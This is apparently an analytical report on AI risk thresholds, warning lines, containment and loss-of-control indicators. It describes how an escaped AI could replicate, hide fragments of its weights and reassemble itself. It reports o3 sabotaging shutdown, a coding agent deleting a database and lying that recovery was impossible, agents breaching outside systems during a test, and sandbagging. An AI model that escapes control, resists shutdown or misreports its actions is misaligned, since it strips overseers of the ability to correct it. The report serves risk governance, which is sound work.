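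The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes the criterion's effect on persuasion, which OpenAI does not track under the framework. The post accepts the reason for the criterion, which is that there is less need to prepare for a harm if people can deal with it after it starts. But it objects that people whom an AI system had persuaded of something might not want to undo the result. This seems logically right, because a remedy is no use if the people who would apply it no longer see anything to remedy. The objection does not show that any AI system can persuade people so thoroughly.

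OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, does cover harmful manipulation. The criteria for tracking may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

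### Why remedies stop working

People might be unable to undo a loss for at least four reasons. Copies of a system may have spread beyond anyone's reach. The system may resist correction. People may depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause too much harm. Or the institutions that would have acted may have lost the power to do so. Most of the serious scenarios involve more than one of these.

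Openly released weights are hard to recall solely because people have copies. The file itself does not resist, and nobody has to depend on it. Developers can still do a little after release, such as trying to trace which base model a harmful variant came from, or watermarking the weights so that investigators can recognize copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that people can defeat both methods with some effort, though both make anonymous misuse harder. The Singapore document regards filtering dangerous material out of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, and developers must do this before training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly puts the critical boundary at the moment when weights become public.

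How much a release adds to the risk depends on what is already available. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well on the test, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little from attackers. The irreversible step is the first release that makes a dangerous ability public. A ban on all open releases would give up benefits such as private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies, so *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would restrict only the most capable tier.

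A self-replicating agent also leaves copies behind, but these copies act. People can get rid of it only if they delete copies faster than it makes them. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.10 new copies a day, and responders delete 15% of the copies each day. The population shrinks by 5% a day, and 1,000 copies fall to about one in 135 days. If responders can delete only 5% a day, the population grows by 5% a day and doubles about every two weeks. The first situation can turn into the second if the copies get better at hiding. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet built any backups. For a self-replicating agent, the point of no return would probably come near the end of that window.

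Such an agent would not have to escape, since somebody could release it on purpose. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that some existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and that scientists have credible fears of AI systems becoming an invasive species online. Like Bengio and colleagues, however, it judges current abilities insufficient for a loss of control.

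The list fits one of Kokotajlo's scenarios less well. In it, a developer still keeps an unaligned system isolated while rivals are about to build their own. The developer can delete its system, and nobody depends on it, but nobody can take back the knowledge of how to build one. If no institution can stop the rivals in time, R(t) is already high, even though no system has escaped or resisted. The world in this scenario never had an institution that could have acted, so the fourth reason should include institutions that nobody created in time as well as those that were lost.

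Isolation may also fail, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from it that sandboxes, environments that cut a program off from other systems, are not enough on their own to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If this works, OpenAI can still delete a dangerous model, but the rivals in Kokotajlo's scenario could still build theirs.

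### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human control that does not require any AI system to escape or rebel. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in 2025, and the Singapore document summarizes it as a process in which AI systems gain increasing economic, cultural and governmental influence. Governments today need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens some power over them. If AI systems did most of this work, that power would weaken, even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

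Dependence and the loss of institutions reinforce each other. The longer people rely on AI systems, the harder it is to go back, and the less power they have to insist on doing so. Gruetzemacher suggests that this could become a loss of control if people lose the skills they need to survive, lose control of infrastructure, or become unable to decide collectively to switch the systems off.

There is some evidence for the first step, in which people lose skills they hand over to AI. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumors without AI help three months after they began using it. The decline is modest, and doctors can retrain while there are still people who know how to teach them. Societies have also depended on electricity for a century without losing control to it, but this is only partly reassuring because power stations do not make decisions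 or advise ministers. There is little data to support the argument for the later steps, in which whole institutions stop answering to people.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI-driven disruption wrecked a country's institutions, it might leave nobody in charge. A red line defined only by AI systems taking power would not cover this.

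In March 2026, a research group at the University of Oxford published a report with Theia Finance Labs proposing thresholds for harm to society as a whole. They call these thresholds Silicon Boundaries, by analogy with the planetary boundaries that environmental scientists use. According to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), societies need a certain level of trust, working institutions, broad participation in the economy, and people healthy enough to take part in public life. A boundary is the point at which the scale or nature of AI begins to erode one of these conditions. The researchers examine nine dimensions, from mental health to financial markets, and expect that crossing one boundary will often make it easier to cross another.

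The proposal's announcement describes a boundary as the point where the harms of AI start to outweigh its benefits, but also warns that crossing one could cause changes from which society cannot recover. These are different conditions, because harms can outweigh benefits for years without being permanent. If chatbots damaged teenagers' mental health, a government could restrict them and much of the harm might pass. The announcement also gives no numerical thresholds, so nobody could yet use the boundaries to order a halt.

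Its most useful claim is that these boundaries move. Jakob Thomä of Theia contrasts them with physical limits on the climate. Strong regulation and institutions push a boundary further away, while weak institutions bring it closer. The same amount of AI could therefore be safe in one country and destabilizing in another, which would make it hard to set a single worldwide red line for this kind of harm.

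### What people could still recover, and at what cost

Research on responding to a loss of control is recent and almost entirely theoretical. Gruetzemacher divides the work into three stages. Responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate. They then neutralize it, so that it cannot return, and finally society recovers from the damage, including the damage that the response has done. There are three classes of containment:

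| Class | What responders shut down | Harm from the response itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data center | Limited |
| 1 | Cloud regions, parts of the internet, or autonomous robots | Possible collapse of supply chains if the outage lasts for days |
| 2 | Power supply and industrial production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably affecting billions of people |

His rule is that responders should use a class of containment only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would do. For Class 2, that means something close to the imminent disempowerment of humanity. If the only remaining way to stop an AI system would itself cause a catastrophe, R(t) stays high whichever option people choose, so they could regain control and still have passed the point of no return.

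Containment alone might not last. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits up its weights and hides the pieces on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When governments begin restoring the networks, the program reassembles the system, which now has information about why its last attempt failed. The surest remedy would be to replace the computers and networks or never reconnect them, but he doubts that anyone would do this except after a near-existential disaster. Other researchers have suggested building AI programs that hunt down the escaped system or compete with it for computing power. Such programs are hypothetical, and one built to hunt the system would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

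Accidents should be easier to handle. When AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash. These breakers would be fairly cheap, and companies could install them now. But Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as an accident, and circuit breakers are poorly suited to it. They respond to sudden trouble and allow a quick restart. Decades of growing dependence might never trip one, and restarting the same systems would restore the dependence.

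He expects preparation to help most, since it could make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though still very harmful. Robots could have hardware that stops working without regular authorization from people, and power stations could have physical switches that no hacker can reach. Reserves of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one. These measures would delay the point of no return.

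Gruetzemacher considers these measures more politically achievable than a slowdown in AI development. That may be true of food reserves, but the whole program is very demanding. Experts would have to list every condition necessary for recovery to stay possible, and many of the protections would do little unless countries adopted them worldwide. He admits it is unclear which organization could manage this. His framework also doesn't cover detecting an incident or verifying what is happening, although nobody could responsibly order a Class 2 shutdown without doing both.

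## How warning lines differ from red lines

Every recovery measure in Gruetzemacher's framework works only if somebody notices the danger in time. Warning lines, which some frameworks call yellow lines or early-warning thresholds, are meant to make that possible. A developer whose model crosses a warning line must take stronger precautions but may continue, whereas crossing a red line means the developer must stop.

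A red line for self-replication might forbid any model that can copy itself to a new server and keep running there without human help. The corresponding warning line might be crossed when a model can complete every step except passing a cloud provider's identity check. The developer could then keep the model off the internet, tighten security around its weights and test whether each new version can pass the check.

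### The Venice statement and the AI-45° Law

Six months after the Beijing meeting, the International Dialogues met in Venice to work out how to enforce the red lines. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability indicating that a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line".

A model below such a threshold needs only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer should submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

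Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer therefore has to show that it is safe, whereas a weaker model is acceptable unless a test finds a problem. Good test results would not be enough, because the signatories thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Showing that a model is safe is hard when nobody can yet measure AI risk with much confidence. If experts had to approve the safety case and no developer could write a convincing one, the warning line would in practice stop development, as a red line does.

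Three months later, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, put both lines on a graph of capability against safety. Its "law" is a recommendation that the two improve at the same rate, which would trace a 45-degree line. The red lines lie below this diagonal, in the region where capability is far ahead of safety. The yellow line comes earlier and marks the point where a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. The proposed responses are much the same as in Venice, with basic testing below the yellow line and more rigorous safeguards above it.

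The paper adopts the five Beijing red lines and adds an account of what they have in common, which the Beijing statement lacked. Yang and colleagues define red lines as those that could lead to irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. This definition fits awkwardly with their graph, because a developer whose system was in the red region could get out by making the system safer, so being there cannot itself be irreversible. The definition makes more sense if the region is where an irreversible catastrophe becomes possible, before one has happened. The graph also can't show how close a real system is to the region, because nobody has a common unit for capability and safety.

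### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, then worked with Concordia AI, which focuses on AI safety in China, to turn the two lines into a procedure. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they published the resulting framework alongside the World AI Conference in July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab's accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies it to 18 models.

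The analysis of each danger has three parts:

- The deployment environment is what the system can reach and use. For cyberattacks, one example is a network of more than 50 hijacked computers.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. For misuse this is an outside attacker, and for loss of control it is the model's own tendency to undermine control.
- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it.

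In the Shanghai framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario in which an environment, a threat source and a capability combine in a way that could contribute to that outcome. These three parts closely resemble the three factors that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for a loss of control. Because a yellow line requires all three parts, a developer may be able to step back from it without making the model less capable, for example by restricting who uses the model or cutting off its access to other computers.

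The two lines create three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone routinely, as long as they keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both "until risks are adequately mitigated".

Shanghai AI Lab finished its tests on 10 July 2025. No model was in the red zone for any danger.

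| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

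The entry for biological and chemical weapons uses a different standard of evidence from the others. Without more detailed study, the testers could not rule out that the models were in the yellow zone, but they had not shown that they were. A cautious developer would act as if the models had entered it, because adding unnecessary safeguards does less harm than wrongly assuming a model can't help with a weapon. Collusion has no zone because the risk depends on how many agents interact, so nobody can judge it from the capability of a single model.

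The models included OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer systems have since far surpassed all three, so the results are now mainly useful as an example of how testers use a score to assign a zone.

### From a hacking test to a zone

One of the two tests for cyberattacks was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. Security professionals use these challenges for training and competition. The threat source here was a moderately skilled attacker using an AI agent to exploit known weaknesses faster.

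The testers gave each agent a virtual machine with standard hacking tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to install more software. Each agent then attempted 40 professional-level challenges from CyBench, a published collection drawn from four competitions. The instructions contained only essential information. Each agent got one run per challenge, with at most three submitted answers and 30 messages, and its score was the percentage of challenges it solved.

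DeepSeek's R1 did best, solving 10 of the 40 challenges (25%). Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each solved nine, and two of the smallest models solved none. The fastest human team had finished all but two of the solved challenges in under 11 minutes, and the other two had taken people 42 and 132 minutes. Agents whose first answer was wrong rarely found the right one. Of the 90 successful solutions across all the models, 83 were correct on the first submission.

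Shanghai AI Lab concluded that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. This seems reasonable, because agents that fail at long tasks and cannot correct their errors would probably be of limited use in a real attack, where plans often go wrong. But it takes judgment to use a score on 40 puzzles to assess a yellow line that concerns an attacker and a real target. Someone more worried about the two long challenges might have drawn the line lower.

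The result also depends on how the testers ran the model. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the challenges with its step-by-step reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on, using the same weights. A model's zone is therefore valid only for the settings and tools the testers tried, and a user who adds better tools may move the model into another zone without the developer knowing.

### The February 2026 update

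In February 2026 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which updated the work on five dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The paper reported results for 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the latest reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. Training models to resist manipulation reduced their shifts of opinion under pressure by up to 62%, without harming their general abilities.

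A model could pass its tests in the green zone and leave that zone later, through a small amount of extra training or simply through use. When 1% to 5% of the data in a later round of training was flawed, models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects. Agents that stored memories and built their own tools could also develop unsafe behavior as they worked, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

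The update's summary and overview table no longer assign zones. The 2025 table had a colored rating for nearly every test, but the 2026 version uses color to mark new or revised tests. Liu and colleagues provide more detail about what the models do and how to reduce the danger, but a government that had tied its rules to the colors could not tell from the new table which rules apply.

### A trigger for halting or the limit of recovery

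The Shanghai framework defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome, but its response to a red-zone model is to suspend work until the risks are under control. Suspending work after a pandemic has started, or after an AI system can no longer be switched off, would be too late. The response makes sense only if the red zone begins before the unacceptable outcome, while suspension can still bring the risk down and crossing the line is still reversible.

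Writers on AI risk use "red line" to mean two things. One is a trigger, a rule that people must stop when a specified sign appears. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes company red lines this way, with developers pausing to work out how to make the system safe before they proceed. The other is the point of no return, beyond which recovery is impossible and stopping no longer helps. A committee can choose where to put a trigger, but it can move the point of no return only by changing what people are able to do.

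As defined earlier, R(t) is the lowest risk that any available policy can achieve, and p is the highest risk that the actors accept. A red line that triggers a halt works only if R(t) is still at or below p when the halt takes effect, which can be some time after the test that revealed the crossing.

A ban on AI systems that have already spread beyond human control would take effect too late. A warning line for the same catastrophe could ban any model that shows in a test that it can copy itself to an outside server. This ban would apply while the developer can still delete the weights.

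People must also still be able to act when a warning line is crossed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that people keep the ability to take over from an AI system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

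| | Warning line | Red line as a trigger | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | Danger is getting closer | A limit that people have decided not to cross | The end of the options that could keep the risk acceptable |
| What fixes its position | A rule | A rule | Technology, time and the actors' options |
| Evidence of a crossing | Test results or incidents, sometimes just a failure to rule the danger out | Convincing evidence of a forbidden ability, action or use | An estimate of what people can still do, possibly made only afterwards |
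| Response | More testing, tighter security, limited release | Halt | Limit the damage |
| Way back | Yes, if precautions work or the alarm was false | Often, by deleting, retraining or withdrawing the system | None that people can rely on |

What a developer must do after crossing a red line depends on whether the line limits risk or the model's abilities. If it limits risk, as the Shanghai response implies, better safeguards may be enough for work to resume. If it limits abilities, the developer has to remove the ability that crossed the line or give up the model.

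Crossing a red line is unacceptable even if the line lies safely before the point of no return. People who know there is room beyond the line will be tempted to use it, but that room is meant to absorb errors and delays, and nobody knows exactly how much there is.

### What makes a good warning indicator

The usefulness of a warning line depends on the indicator used to tell whether a model has crossed it. A good indicator gives an early signal, lies on the causal path to the harm, is measurable, and is hard to game. The Shanghai cyber tests show how difficult it is to find an indicator that meets all four criteria.

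Besides the hacking challenges, the laboratory gave its models multiple-choice exams on cybersecurity. On one of them, CyberMetric, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b scored 83% and DeepSeek's R1 scored 95%, but Llama solved none of the hacking challenges while R1 solved 10. The exam is easy to mark, but knowing the right answers is only a small part of carrying out an attack. If a warning line had been based on this exam, either nearly every model would have crossed it or it would have depended on differences of a few points.

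The hacking challenges are closer to the harm, but they give less warning. Weak models score zero whether they are nearly able to attack or nowhere near it. Shanghai AI Lab found a rough threshold effect on its scale of overall capability, which runs from 0 to 1. Models below 0.4 solved almost nothing, and the risk was clearly higher for models above 0.8. Overall capability may therefore give earlier warning of hacking ability, but it is a vaguer signal because it also rises with almost every other skill.

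A better indicator might be how long people take to complete the challenges that agents can solve. Testers could track this time from 11 minutes to 42 minutes and then to several hours, and set a warning line well below the time a serious attack would take them. This would work only if the challenges stayed similar to real attacks as they got longer.

Outsiders must also be able to check the measurement. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that companies' capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed one. They warn that without common minimum thresholds, companies could compete by lowering their standards. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* proposes merging the companies' thresholds into a minimum that all the major developers already support, and publicly tracking how close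 models are to it.

Concordia AI already runs a public monitor of this general kind. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of its first results from 2025, reports that over one year the highest risk index rose 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures show the direction of change, but a 50% rise could leave a model far from danger or well into it, depending on where the index started and where the line is. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* that the indices had since risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold is more useful to a regulator than knowing the percentage rise, provided that someone has already decided what must happen after a crossing.

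Gaming can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Developers can make it look safer by training it to refuse the exact questions in a safety test. The hacking agents had internet access and were working on published challenges, so they could in principle have looked up solutions, which would have made them seem more dangerous. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging and which the Shanghai tests count as a danger in its own right. Keeping the questions secret makes some of this harder, but then outsiders can't check the test.

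### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of new models are truly close to a red line. A test detects 90% of those models but also raises an alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models:

- 50 are close to the line, and the test catches 45 of them.
- 950 are not, and the test wrongly flags 95 of them.

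The test raises 140 alarms, of which 45 are real, or about 32%. In general, if b is the share of models that are close to the line, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The test can give two false alarms in a row while working as designed. An official who heard that it was "90% accurate" might expect nine alarms in ten to be real, and might start to ignore the test after those two. But a model that sets it off is more than six times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, and only five of the 860 models that pass are close to the line.

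A second test can help separate real alarms from false ones. If testers give it only to the 140 flagged models, and it has the same error rates as the first test but makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 40 of the 45 real alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones. About 81% of the confirmed alarms will be real. But the two tests together will miss nearly 10 of the 50 dangerous models, up from five with the first test alone. The gain disappears if both tests have the same flaw, such as questions that all the models saw in training.

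Testers could instead miss fewer dangerous models by treating a model as having crossed the line whenever they can't rule that out, as happened with biological weapons in July 2025. This rule might catch 98% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 30% of the rest, in which case only 15% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

These figures are a good reason to have two lines with different responses. Extra testing and tighter security can be worth having even if two alarms in three are false. A halt is much more expensive, so a red line normally calls for stronger evidence, though how much stronger depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. As models improve and more of them come close to the line, a larger share of alarms will be real. If 30% of new models were close to the line, about 79% of the first test's alarms would be real. Officials who had learned to distrust the test when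 danger was rare would then be ignoring mostly real alarms.

### Five alert levels for loss of control

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies listed in advance what an enemy's preparations for an attack would look like, then checked reports against the list. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies this method to AI.

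An indicator is a behavior to watch for, while an indication is evidence that the behavior has happened. The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. For example, resisting shutdown is a form of self-preservation, and one indication of it is that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials in an experiment.

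The Institute then defines five alert levels above a normal baseline.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
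| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

The Shanghai zones rate one model by what it could do, while these levels rate the whole situation by what AI systems have already done. Incidents can show whether a system tends to use its abilities in harmful ways, which an ability test misses. But the level can't rise above 2 until deployed systems misbehave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in use at scale and may act too fast for people to contain them.

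Their chart also marks a threshold above which nobody can restore systems to a safe state without destructive measures. Level 5, where corrections no longer work, is above this threshold, so it is close to a limit of recovery and would be useless as a trigger for a halt. A government using this scale would have to act at Level 3 or earlier to leave a reasonable margin. The scale does not assign a response to each level, and the Institute plans to publish mitigation strategies separately.

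The report does not assign a current level, but its evidence rules out the two lowest. It finds that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, research and deployed systems. The criteria for the higher levels are hard to apply. The coding agent that wiped a company's database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The Institute regards this as both deception and a rudimentary form of self-preservation. Two indicators in one system are a sign of Level 3, and concealment and measurable harm are signs of Level 4. Yet Stix and colleagues put the same incident in their mildest category, because it was cheap and easy to contain. Their classification seems more useful for judging the damage done, while the Institute's seems more useful for identifying behavior that might cause more damage in a stronger system.

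The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to place on the scale, which assumes that an agent's actions during a test stay within the test. The agents were under evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they entered another company's real systems, which suggests at least Level 2.

An alert level based on incidents also depends on people reporting them. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a widespread problem could look like a few isolated cases, and the alert would stay at Level 2 when it should be at Level 4.

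## Why action must start before the line

A warning line helps only if people can finish responding before AI systems reach the red line. How early the warning line must come depends on how long the response takes, how fast the systems are improving and how inaccurate the tests may be.

### The timing argument

1. Past the point of no return, nothing the actors can do will bring the risk back to a level they accept.
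2. Every response takes time, because people have to notice the warning, decide what to do and make the measure work.
3. The abilities of AI systems keep rising during that time.
4. Nobody knows exactly where the line is, and tests can misjudge how close a system is to it.

If people start to respond only when a system reaches the line, their measures will take effect after the system has crossed it. Even a response timed to finish as the system reaches the line may be too late, because people may have put the line in the wrong place or misjudged how close the system is to it. The trigger for action must therefore come early enough to leave time for the response plus a safety margin.

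The first premise is true by definition, but it applies to a red line only if the line is at or near the point of no return. A line drawn much earlier already includes some margin, and adding another full margin in front of it would count the same caution twice.

### Calculating the trigger

Suppose that the measured ability doubles every D months and that the response takes L months. While people are responding, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). Suppose also that tests may understate the ability by a factor of k. The trigger then has to be low enough that a system which is k times better than its score, and which improves throughout the response, only just reaches the line at the end:

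trigger level = line / (k × 2^(L/D))

In a hypothetical example, the line is set at tasks that would take a human expert 1,600 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. The response takes 12 months, with 3 months between tests, 3 to decide and 6 to act. Tests may understate ability by half, so k is 2. If ability doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times during the response, and the trigger is 1,600 / (2 × 8), or 100 hours. If it doubles every 2 months, it doubles six times, and the trigger is 1,600 / (2 × 64), or 12.5 hours.

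The two triggers come almost equally long before the line. The lead time is L + D × log₂(k), which is 16 months in the slower case and 14 in the faster one. But people can't see when a future model will reach the line, so they have to rely on a model's score, and the score at which they must act differs between the two cases by a factor of eight.

### METR's task-length trend

AI ability can be measured in hours of human work. METR, a US research group that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Testers give AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run each task six times. They then fit a curve of the agent's success rate against the time human experts needed, and find the task length at which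 it crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. The last column below shows the formula's result for each doubling time, with the other invented figures from the example unchanged.

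| Period | Doubling time | Trigger for a line at 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 220 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 116 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 47 hours |

The doubling time depends on the set of tasks as well as the period measured. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

More recent evidence suggests a faster pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi, the assessment's central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

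That finding concerns an index of overall ability rather than task length. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that a similar index rises about five points each time task length doubles. If such a relation holds, doubling the index's pace would halve the doubling time for task length, from 131 days to about two months or from 89 days to about six weeks. With a six-week doubling time, the trigger in the example would be about 3 hours, which is below METR's estimate of 3.6 hours for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025.

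The example shows that a year is a very long response time at the current pace of AI progress. Its line is invented, so it is not evidence that AI has passed a real trigger.

### How far the readings can be wrong

METR's longest time-horizon estimates are also its least certain. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes some tasks the model cannot do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so someone using the 12.5-hour trigger could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

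In May 2026 METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the test could not have enforced the 100-hour trigger either. The problem has persisted, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. One way around it is to infer task length from a general index. Naam cites such an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. That would be well past the lower trigger and less than two doublings short of the higher one.

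The example's value of k is not especially cautious. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 4 months, raising k to 2.3 would lower the trigger from 100 hours to 87. Raising k to 5.5, the ratio of the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to its central estimate, would lower the trigger to 36 hours.

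The testing setup adds to the error. When METR moved to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-4o on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Developers also have unreleased models stronger than the ones outsiders can test.

### Why task length is only a stand-in for danger

A model that can finish a month-long software project is not necessarily dangerous, and a harmful step in biology might take an expert only an afternoon. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Task length also doesn't measure two of the three factors behind a loss of control, which are whether a system tends to misuse its abilities and what it has access to.

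The 50% success rate is a convention too. A criminal who can try a hundred times may need much less than 50%, while a system that had to deceive its developers for months without a mistake would need far more. A time horizon also averages over uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's older tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

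Increasing task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The example's triggers are well above this range, but models passed through it in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect how little difficulty increases there.

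The most serious criticism of METR's tasks is that, unlike most work, they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents do on the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. From such data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

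This is a good reason not to treat 1,600 benchmark hours as ten months of real work. It does not by itself make the trigger too low, because a constant gap between the benchmark and real work affects the line and the trigger equally. The gap would matter if it were growing, as Naam argues, because ability at real work would then be doubling more slowly than ability on the benchmark.

Average scores can also mislead, because how dangerous a model is depends on how well it does the particular tasks a harmful plan requires. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

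### Which responses are slow

A developer can halt a computing job in seconds, as OpenAI's halt system is designed to do. If halting a job were always enough, the trigger could be as high as 800 hours, because it would only have to allow for possible error in the test. The table gives the trigger for slower responses, using the same line and the same k.

| Response time | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if ability doubles every 2 months |
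|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 800 hours | 800 hours |
| 3 months | 476 hours | 283 hours |
| 6 months | 283 hours | 100 hours |
| 12 months | 100 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 24 months | 12.5 hours | 12 minutes |

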